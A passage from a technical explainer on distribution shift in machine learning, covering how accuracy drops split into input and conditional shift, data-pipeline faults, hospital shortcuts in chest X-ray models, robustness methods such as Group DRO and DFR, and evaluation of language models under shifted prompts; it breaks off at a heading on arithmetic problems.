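These weights never exceed 1, which makes the estimates more stable. In the example, a night image from the source counts 2.3 times as much as a daylight image, whereas it would count nine times as much with importance weights. The method needs labels from the target, but only enough to measure accuracy, which takes fewer than training a new model.

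Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census records, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. They built each shift themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| Shift | What the method found | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education missing from the data | Large conditional term | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Training only on people aged 25 or under | Mostly new inputs | Train on people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
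| Training with too many people aged 25 or under | Mostly changed inputs, with a larger shared-inputs term | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

The first case is a conditional shift caused by an omitted variable, education. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it than people in the other state, so two people with identical records have different chances of having a job if they live in different states.

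The split also depends on how the tester describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues applied it to satellite images, using a model's internal features instead of the raw pixels. They compared standard training with DANN, a method that trains a network to produce similar features for source and target images. DANN reduced the part of the drop due to changed features, but the conditional part grew and target accuracy was no better. Making the features of two sets of images more similar can also remove information about their labels.

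### How often conditional shift dominates

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to census and traffic records to create the WhyShift benchmark. They trained XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, on one state, city or year and tested it on others. Conditional shift accounted for more than half the accuracy drop in 87.2% of 169 source-target pairs, and for more than 60% of the drop in 70.2% of the pairs.

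The percentages are less exact than they look. Liu and colleagues say the 169 pairs are those where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, but they also give 169 as the number of all possible pairs in their settings, and accuracy fell by only 6.4 points in one of those. Their introduction puts the share of drops due mainly to conditional shift at 80%. The general result held up in an August 2025 revision, which covered eight datasets and 172 pairs and again found conditional shift to be the most common kind.

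The seven pairs were chosen to show the range. The last column gives R² for the relation between source and target accuracy across 22 training methods, each with 200 settings.

| Task | Source and target | Drop | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
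| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York in 2010, New York in 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger and older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

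Liu and colleagues found few natural cases in which changed inputs dominated, so they constructed the last shift by changing the age mix. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy better in the two settings where changed inputs dominated than in the other five. But among those five, R² doesn't fall steadily as the conditional share rises.

There is probably so much conditional shift because tabular records leave out a lot of relevant information. The nine columns in the income data can't capture everything about a local economy, whereas a photograph usually contains what people need to label it. The datasets cover only economics and traffic, so the percentages may not apply to medical records.

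*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which covers 15 tasks in areas such as health and finance, partly supports the WhyShift results. It found that accuracy tended to fall more when label frequencies changed more, and such changes usually alter p(y | x) as well. But it also found a linear trend between source and target accuracy, so the weak relation between them in WhyShift may not hold for tabular data in general.

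### Finding the cases behind the drop

Opposite changes in accuracy between groups can cancel in the conditional term. Suppose accuracy at the new site had fallen from 95% to 90% in daylight but risen from 60% to 80% at night. On the shared mix, the conditional term would be only −0.1 points.

Liu and colleagues therefore look for the kinds of input for which p(y | x) changed most. They fit one model to the source labels and another to the target labels, weighting both samples to resemble the shared distribution. They then train a small decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differ. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people who work long hours in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

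Those jobs depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so Liu and colleagues added a census variable for how well a person speaks English. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same variable did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, so it corrected for a difference between two places rather than making the model more robust in general. They also tried adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican records to the training data, and records from the group the tree had found helped more than randomly chosen ones. They present the case as an illustration, and it covers only one pair of places.

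*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first tests whether any subgroup has lost an unacceptable amount of accuracy because of changed inputs or changed outcomes. If one has, the method searches for the variables that explain the loss. In experiments on real data, the results suggested targeted fixes that reduced the loss.

### Data faults that look like a new population

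All these methods assume that a recorded value means the same thing in the source and target data. A software fault can break this assumption even if the population stays the same.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. Recorded activity falls in the same way if the software fails to match users with their listening history (a failed join) and fills in zeros, but this doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel.

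Suppose 10% of users are inactive and 40% of them cancel, compared with 5% of everyone else. A failed join then sets recorded activity to zero for a random half of all users. Now 55% of users have a recorded activity of zero, but only 11% of those users cancel. A tester who reweights the old data to contain 55% inactive users would expect 24% of all users to cancel, but the true rate is still 8.5%.

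Leest and colleagues measured how much error such mistakes cause in estimates of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Optimal transport, in the last column, pairs new records with old labelled ones and assumes that only the recorded values changed.

| What changed | Error if assuming no change | Error of reweighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
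| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed was more accurate than using either method.

Data faults can appear in different terms of the decomposition. False zeros look like the genuine zeros in the source, so they appear as a conditional shift. A change of units can move every value outside the source's range, so the drop seems to come from entirely new kinds of patient. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a result of 1.0 becomes 88.4. Dividing the new values by 88.4 corrects the fault and avoids the expense of labelling thousands of new cases.

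To tell faults from real changes, Leest and colleagues use records of how the data pipeline ran, such as whether a join succeeded, how old a stored summary is and which software version computed a value. They reproduce the fault on old labelled data, then reweight those data using only variables the fault didn't affect. When the fault was missing values, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points on 12 tabular tasks, compared with 2.6 for ordinary reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

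Rerunning the same test with a fault undone estimates how much repairing it would help. In the streaming example, where Leest and colleagues followed five faults over twelve weeks, the size of a fault was a poor guide to which one to repair first. In week 6, the join with user profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have helped little, while correcting a table of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the currency units would have helped most. By week 12, updating an old summary of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score.

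These tests used simulated faults, and in the main experiments the method was given the identity of each fault. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled almost doubled for unknown reasons.

### Chest X-rays in different hospitals

Any of these causes can contribute to a drop in accuracy at a new hospital. So can a model's reliance on the wrong part of the image, which the decomposition doesn't identify by itself.

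*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, models did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

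Pneumonia was present in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the images with pneumonia in the joint test set and 20% of those without it. A network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without any information about the lungs, gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86.

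Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by resampling the training images. When both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When they made the rate ten times higher at one hospital, the model's score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Since only the rates differed, this is strong evidence that the model was using the hospital as a cue. A simpler check is to calculate AUROC within each hospital, where knowing the hospital cannot raise the score.

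Differences in a model's error rates between groups of patients may not carry over to a new hospital either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models for X-rays, skin images and eye scans in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using data that included six chest X-ray collections. The models used signs of patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts. Training methods that corrected for this reduced the differences on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models whose internal features contained less demographic information tended to stay fairer on the new data.

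The gap between two groups' error rates at a new hospital equals the gap at the old hospital plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changed. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in both women and men at the first hospital, but 19% in women and 13% in men at the second. The gap grows from zero to 6 percentage points. To explain this gap, a tester has to decompose the drop in accuracy separately for women and men.

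Labels can also change the score, as the three definitions of sepsis did at Mass General Brigham. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (2021) describes a model whose AUROC was 5% to 11% higher on outside images than on images from its own collection. The human readers agreed on more of the outside images, and the model also did better on such images in its own collection. The higher score therefore came from easier images with clearer labels, not from an unusual ability to handle new hospitals.

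Ulichney and Coston point out that missing labels can also look like a conditional shift. This can happen when one hospital tests everyone for a disease and another tests only patients who look unwell.

Many studies report a drop in accuracy without finding its cause. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023), AUROC fell from 0.73–0.78 on the original test set to 0.65–0.67 on a larger, newer one. The researchers examined when each image was taken and the patients' vaccination status, age, sex and disease severity. They concluded that a lack of generalizability may explain the result, but this restates the drop without explaining it. With a labelled sample from both periods, they could have estimated how much of the drop came from changed inputs.

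### Choosing a remedy

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Failed joins, changed units or outdated values | Repair the data and measure accuracy again |
| A different labelling rule in the target | Decide which rule users need, relabel under it and retrain |
| A large conditional term under the same labelling rule | Add the missing variable, or label target cases and retrain |
| A large new-inputs term | Collect and label more of those inputs |
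| A large shared-inputs term | Reweight the training data |
| Reliance on a cue such as the hospital | Train a different model on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label |

The investigation starts with data faults because they distort every other measurement. The labelling rule comes next because the relabelling check described earlier needs only a few hundred examples and can save a round of retraining.

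Some drops have no remedy in the model, because the new inputs are harder for any model to predict. Liu and colleagues use a measure, relative regret, that can show this:

relative regret = (the source model's error on the target)/(the lowest error that any model of the same type can reach there) − 1.

If the source model is wrong on 25% of target cases and a model trained on target data is wrong on 24%, relative regret is about 4%, and retraining would improve accuracy by only one percentage point. If the model trained on target data is wrong on only 15%, relative regret is 67% and new training data would be worth paying for. Calculating relative regret takes enough target labels to train a model, so it suits a developer who already has labels from one site and is deciding whether to collect them at others.

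## Checking whether a training method improves robustness

The remedies in the previous section repair a drop in accuracy after a developer has found its cause. Other training methods aim to prevent the drop by making the model more accurate on rare groups or unfamiliar inputs. Papers that propose such methods usually report higher worst-group accuracy than standard training achieves by minimising average loss. Part of that gain can come from other sources, such as more careful tuning or extra labels.

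### The main remedies

In standard training, a group with 1% of the examples supplies only 1% of the terms in the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) removes this dependence on size. If L_k(θ) is the average loss in group k for a model with parameters θ, the objective is

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_k L_k(θ),

where the weights q_k can't be negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice the algorithm moves the weights gradually. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, write out the steps, which repeat throughout training:

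1. Compute the average loss L_k in each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_k by exp(η L_k), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change θ slightly to reduce Σ q_k L_k, using the new weights.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, the loss is 1.5 in one group and 0.1 in the others, and η is 0.1. The worst group's weight rises from 25% to 27.7% after one step and would reach 85% after 20 steps if the losses stayed the same. A common variant also adds C/√n_k to the loss of a group with n_k examples, because a low training loss on a small group is weak evidence of a low loss on new examples. With C = 5, this adds 0.67 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set and 0.08 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

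Rebalancing is a simpler method, in which the developer either draws equal numbers of examples from each group or divides each example's loss by the size of its group. If nobody has recorded the attribute, the developer can only balance the labels, which may achieve very little. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the total weight in standard training, 25% with balanced groups and 2.5% with balanced labels.

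A third method retrains only the last layer of a neural network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that combines them. The developer freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer h on balanced data. In the version called deep feature reweighting (DFR), as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write it, h minimises

(1/number of groups) × Σ (average loss in group g) + γ‖h‖²,

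where γ penalises large weights. If the frozen features describe both the bird and the background, the new layer can rely on the bird. It can't make up for a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

The fourth remedy is larger pretraining, in which the developer starts with a model trained on more varied data and then fine-tunes it (continues training it) on the data for the task.

### What SubpopBench found

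Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets in a benchmark called SubpopBench. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, picked the best on validation data (held-out data for choosing among models), and repeated the training with three random seeds. In their main comparison, the attributes were unknown in both the training and validation data, so methods that need groups had to use the labels instead.

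| Method | Average worst-group accuracy | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.9% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 27.7% |
| Balanced sampling | 64.3% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% |
| CRT (retrains the last layer) | 66.1% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 31.1% |
| DFR | 66.2% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 26.3% |

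DFR's gains average 6.3 points but vary widely between datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 34 points on four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays) and fell slightly on six of the other eight. CheXpert, one of the X-ray sets, accounts for 2.8 of the 6.3 points. Four of the other methods did worse than standard training on average.

Yang and colleagues balanced feature training and classifier training separately to find out which benefits. For each type of shift, they averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over the datasets where that shift dominates.

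| Main type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, standard training apparently learned usable features, but the classifier combined them badly. Better features helped under attribute imbalance, though even there the gain was small. When attributes are unseen in training, reweighting can't help the missing groups because the training data contain no examples of them. Testing a method only on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore covers only the kind of shift that many existing methods already handle well.

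### Choosing which version to keep

A training run produces many saved versions of a model, and the developer has to choose one to keep. Yang and colleagues tried several rules for choosing it on six datasets, with models from many training methods. For each rule, they measured how far the chosen version's worst-group accuracy fell below that of the best version available.

| Keep the version with the highest | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert |
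|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any label) | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Average of the accuracies for each label | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.3 points |
| AUROC | 8.4 points | 12.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 points | 30.9 points |

Selecting models by overall accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by more than twice as much as DFR raised it. Researchers could therefore train two models identically, select one by overall accuracy and the other by worst-group accuracy, and report a large improvement. The size of the drop varies a lot. Its standard deviation is 25 points on CheXpert, and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, the average drop was only 1.9 points.

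Worst-class accuracy doesn't require attribute labels, so anyone with a validation set labelled by class can use it. It worked least well on CelebA, probably because only about 6% of the blond people in that dataset are men, so accuracy on the label "blond" is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men.

### What pretraining can and can't fix

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs missing from its fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases in those data. They start from logistic regression, with labels y of 1 or −1 and the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) for weights w. The gradient of this loss is a multiple of x, so each training step changes w only by adding multiples of the training inputs. Any part of w perpendicular to all of those inputs keeps its initial value. If the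 loss has a minimum, training therefore ends at

final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs),

where w* depends only on the training data.

Suppose an image has two features, and the second is 0 in every daylight image and 3 at night. Training on daylight images sets the first weight to 2, whatever its starting value, and doesn't change the second. If the second weight started at −1, a night image with features (1, 3) and label 1 gets a score of 2 − 3 = −1, which is wrong. If pretraining had set that weight to 0, the image gets a score of 2, which is right. Both models give the same answers on daylight images. Pretraining also doesn't change how much the model relies on the first feature, even if that feature is a spurious cue.

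The proof doesn't cover neural networks, in which the starting point can also affect what the model learns from familiar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore altered ImageNet to create four shifts. Two contained no new kinds of input. In one of these, a colour tint was correlated with the label only in training, and in the other, the frequency of each class changed. The remaining two shifts did add new kinds of input: unseen tints in one and upside-down images in the other. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models and measured their effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on unshifted data predicts. Effective robustness was close to zero on the shifts without new kinds of input and substantial on the shifts with them.

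They found a similar contrast in existing test sets when they compared 55 pretrained models with the trend for 78 models trained from scratch. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings, some pretrained models were far above the trend. "Extrapolation" here means going beyond the fine-tuning data, not necessarily the pretraining data, because web collections contain many drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed such images from CLIP's training data, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half.

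If pretraining lets a model handle unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data can be small and uniform as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair colour. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 carefully debiased examples was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, whose training set has 162,770 images. A developer who can't remove the bias from a large collection can still check 64 images by hand. But the test covered a single known bias, and a developer who doesn't know which attribute is spurious can't balance the data for it.

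Other results seem to favour pretraining more generally. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently as they switched the pretraining data from ordinary ImageNet to ImageNet-21K and then to the still larger SWAG collection. The larger Plex models of Tran and colleagues were also more accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet.

These findings are compatible, because a model can become more accurate under shift without relying less on a spurious cue. In the earlier Waterbirds example, models that were better at recognising the bird scored higher on the target, although they all relied equally on the background. Worst-group accuracy can rise in this way while effective robustness stays near zero. Plex's total gain includes the effect of its additions to the pretrained network, so it doesn't measure pretraining alone.

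### Tabular foundation models in 2026

The same question arises for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and can then use the labeled rows of a new table to predict labels for other rows without further training. TabPFN, one of the best known, was pretrained on synthetic tables. Kim and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which an attribute matched the label in 90% of training rows and 50% of test rows. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over the four groups but was about 31% in the worst one. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' claim that pretraining does not remove dataset bias.

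Kim and colleagues' own method, DR-TFM, needs no group labels because it clusters the training rows within each label by their TabPFN features, then applies Group DRO with the clusters as groups. It changes only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model), which control how much each prediction draws on each labelled row. The table gives averages over five datasets, including census incomes and online shopping sessions.

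| Method | Average over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN, no fine-tuning | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN, standard fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| TabPFN, fine-tuning with balanced labels | 73.7% | 48.4% |
| GEORGE (clusters and Group DRO, without TabPFN) | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| DR-TFM | 79.3% | 72.6% |

The training objective mattered far more than the choice of which parameters to fine-tune. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all of TabPFN, replacing average loss with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 48.0% to 69.0%. The method also raised worst-group accuracy by 15 to 22 points on four other tabular foundation models.

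The 30 baselines don't include adjusting TabPFN's decision threshold, which would take little compute. Labels are often uneven in these datasets (about 85% of the shopping sessions end without a purchase), so a model that predicts the more likely label will tend to miss the rarer one. A developer could leave TabPFN unchanged and lower the probability at which it predicts the rarer label, choosing the threshold by worst-class accuracy on validation data. Each of DR-TFM's clusters contains a single label, so Group DRO corrects for rare labels as well as rare groups, and it isn't clear how much of the 25-point gain a new threshold would have matched. The selection rules also differed. DR-TFM was selected by worst-cluster accuracy, whereas the ordinary neural network in the comparison, which scored 44.7%, was selected by overall accuracy.

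On a second set of census data, the average gain within three states was only 4.3 points, and in Massachusetts worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. It also fell, from 71.9% to 66.4%, when the model was trained on Massachusetts data and tested on Michigan data. Performance recovered when Kim and colleagues supplied the true groups, so they suggest that the clusters in that case didn't match the groups in the test. On the five main datasets, using eight clusters per label instead of two lowered worst-group accuracy to 61.4%.

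### What "without group labels" can mean

Some methods train without group labels but still use them in the validation data. Wang and colleagues collected published results for such methods. These results can be compared with those in SubpopBench that were obtained without any group labels. JTT, one of the methods in the table, trains a model once, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

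| Method | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, group labels in the validation data |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| DFR | 73.7% | 88.3% |

JTT used the validation groups only to choose among models, while DFR also fitted its last layer to them. Standard training without group labels scored 57.6% in one source and 46.9% in the other, so the sources differ in other ways too. Even so, JTT scored lower than standard training in the first source and 34 points higher in the second.

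Wang and colleagues' own method, ProME, also uses validation groups. It divides the training examples into two halves according to how clearly the model's features support the correct label, and penalises differences in loss between the halves. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the model on the validation groups and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. ProME averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, against 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same labels. About three-quarters of that lead comes from CivilComments. The figures for the other methods come from their original papers, which used different set-ups.

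In a more informative controlled test on Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues varied the first stage of training and then retrained the last layer the same way each time.

| First stage | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ProME | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Halves divided by loss instead | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No penalty for differences between halves | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Halves taken from a separate, fixed model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

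The range shrinks from 12.2 to 1.3 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs. ProME's first stage has no visible advantage once every variant gets a new last layer. Comparing several retrained versions did raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from 86.9% to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

The data used to train the new layer made the largest difference. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with the validation images and 73.8% with group-balanced training images, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap was less than two percentage points.

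### Checks for a claimed gain

1. Both methods should have the same tuning budget and selection rule. Suppose the settings of a method that doesn't help at all vary in worst-group accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 16 settings will then average about 3.5 points more than a single setting chosen at random, so a tuned method can seem better than an untuned baseline.
2. Both methods should have the same group information. A paper should state whether it used group labels for training, for fitting the last layer or for choosing among models. If the new method uses a validation set with group labels, standard training followed by last-layer retraining on that set is the baseline to beat.
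3. Each method needs several random seeds. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per method give a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points for the difference, and ten give about ±1.4. Sampling error from small test groups comes on top of this.
4. The test should include more than one type of shift. A gain on Waterbirds supports a claim about spurious correlations, but a claim about subpopulation shift in general also needs datasets with attribute imbalance and unseen attributes. The paper should give the change on each dataset as well as the average, so that readers can see whether one or two datasets produced most of the gain.

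## Testing language models and AI agents under shift

Most of the tests described so far compare a known source with a known target and score each prediction against one correct label. Testers of language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, rarely have all three. Developers disclose little about their training data, so a tester usually can't tell whether a prompt is new to the model. Users can type anything, so nobody can list the inputs in advance. A request for a story or a cover letter also has many good answers. Agents are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking system, and these tools can change while the request stays the same.

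### Stand-ins for source, target and group

| System | Source | Target | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that an organisation fine-tuned on its users' prompts | The fine-tuning prompts and answers | Prompts that arrive later or from other users | Users, regions, dialects |
| General assistant with undisclosed training data | Benchmark questions in their original form | The same questions reworded or with new numbers | Subjects, languages |
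| Agent | Tasks with the usual instructions and tools | The same tasks with reworded instructions, tool faults or new data formats | Types of task or customer |

In the first row, the tester knows at least the last part of the source data, even if the pretraining data are secret. In the other two rows, the "source" is only a reference condition, because the training data may already have included similar variations.

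Testers also need a substitute for the label. Sometimes a program can check the result, for example by confirming that a customer's booking has changed as requested. For open-ended requests, testers often ask a person or another language model to choose the better of two answers, though this doesn't show whether either is good enough.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, built a framework called LENS for the first row of the table. Their prompts come from WildChat, a collection of about a million queries from people who got free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share their conversations. They kept the English conversations, and only the first prompt and first answer of each. They then divided these 479,000 pairs in three ways:

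- by time, into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts, which they call months;
- by user, into eight groups according to when a person (identified by IP address) first appeared and how many prompts that person sent per day;
- by place, into nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Seegmiller and Preum created 192 settings by pairing a training set, the source, with a different target. Each setting compared a model fine-tuned on prompts and answers from the source with an "oracle" fine-tuned on those from the target. Both models answered the same 100 new prompts from the target, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They did this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 81 source models and 57,600 comparisons.

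The main measure of how much the prompts differed was MAUVE, which turns each text into a list of numbers, sorts the texts into clusters and compares how often texts from the two samples fall into each cluster. Scores are near 1 for similar samples and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differs | Settings | MAUVE | Source model loses | Source model wins | Tie |
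|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The abstract describes these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)", but a loss here means a lost comparison, not a fall in accuracy. Suppose users would accept 90 of 100 answers from either model, but the judge finds the oracle's answer slightly better in 88 cases. The loss rate is 88%, although both models satisfy users equally often. Even two equally good models would each lose 42% of comparisons if they tied in 16%. The loss rate minus the win rate is easier to interpret because it is zero for equally good models. It is 7 points for time, 85 for user group and 87 for place.

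The comparison measures how much a model would gain from training on the target, so it is closer to the relative regret described in an earlier section than to an accuracy drop. It can help an operator decide whether to collect new data, but it doesn't show whether the current model still works.

### Why the user groups lost so much more

The user groups differed from one another less than the time periods did, as measured by MAUVE, but their source models lost almost twice as often. The user groups were also closest together on the other three measures of shift that Seegmiller and Preum tried.

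Differences in the training sets probably explain much of this. In one time setting, the source model learned from months 0 to 3, the oracle from months 0 to 7, and both answered prompts from month 7. About half of the oracle's examples therefore came from months the source model also learned from, and only about an eighth came from month 7. In the comparisons of users and places, all of the oracle's examples came from the target and none of the source model's did. The results for one pair of places support this explanation. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons in California. The figures for time and user group therefore can't show which kind of change does more harm. A fairer test would train the oracle for each month on that month alone.

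The source models won only 1% or 2% of the comparisons, which is still surprising. Better training data in some groups can't explain this, because every pair of groups appears in both directions. If one group's data produced a better model in general, that model should also have won many comparisons on the other group's prompts. So the oracle's advantage must be specific to its own group.

One possible cause is near-duplicate prompts across the training and test sets. LENS removes exact duplicates but splits the data by prompt, not by user, so the same person's prompts can be in both sets. When Seegmiller and Preum read some of the prompts, they found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. An oracle trained on such a template would have a large advantage, which would carry over to returning users but not to new ones. Keeping all of each person's prompts in the same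 set would test this.

The judge also needs to be checked. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples as a baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. Two models fine-tuned on separate random samples from one group should win equally often. If they don't, something other than shift is affecting the verdicts, such as the order of the answers in the judge's prompt.

LENS treats all these changes as covariate shift, but the answers in WildChat come from various OpenAI models. If people in a later month used a newer model, the same prompt would tend to get a different answer, which is a conditional shift.

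The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the two smaller ones, losing 89% of its comparisons across user groups while they lost 85% and 88%. All three are small by 2026 standards and learned from at most 10,000 examples per setting, so the results apply more to specialised models, such as customer-service bots, than to the leading general assistants.

### Reworded benchmark questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and kept the answer options the same. On average, models changed their answer at least once across the original question and its five paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions.

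Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on typical mixtures of original and paraphrased questions, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

The count of 28 is good evidence that rewording tends to lower scores, but it doesn't show that the drops are large. Lunardi and colleagues counted a model as worse if its original score was above the middle half of 1,000 scores from random mixtures of wordings. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so those scores lie close together. If a fifth of a model's answers depend on the wording, the middle half extends only about 0.1 points either side of the median, so a drop of a fraction of a point is enough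 for the model to count as worse.

Some of the drop may come from flaws in the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments naturally. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, models choose the ending that fits an unfinished passage, so a paraphrase that supplies its own ending could make the right option wrong. As evidence that their paraphrases preserve meaning, they cite the rise in the number of distinct answers models gave as wordings were added. But that number can't fall when wordings are added, whatever the quality of the paraphrases. They leave manual checks to future work.

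Their results also show why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the correlation was strongly positive (0.79). Four of the weakest models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, each close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is what would happen if each chose the same option number every time, which would make it perfectly robust to rewording but only about as accurate as guessing.

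### New numbers in arithmetic problems

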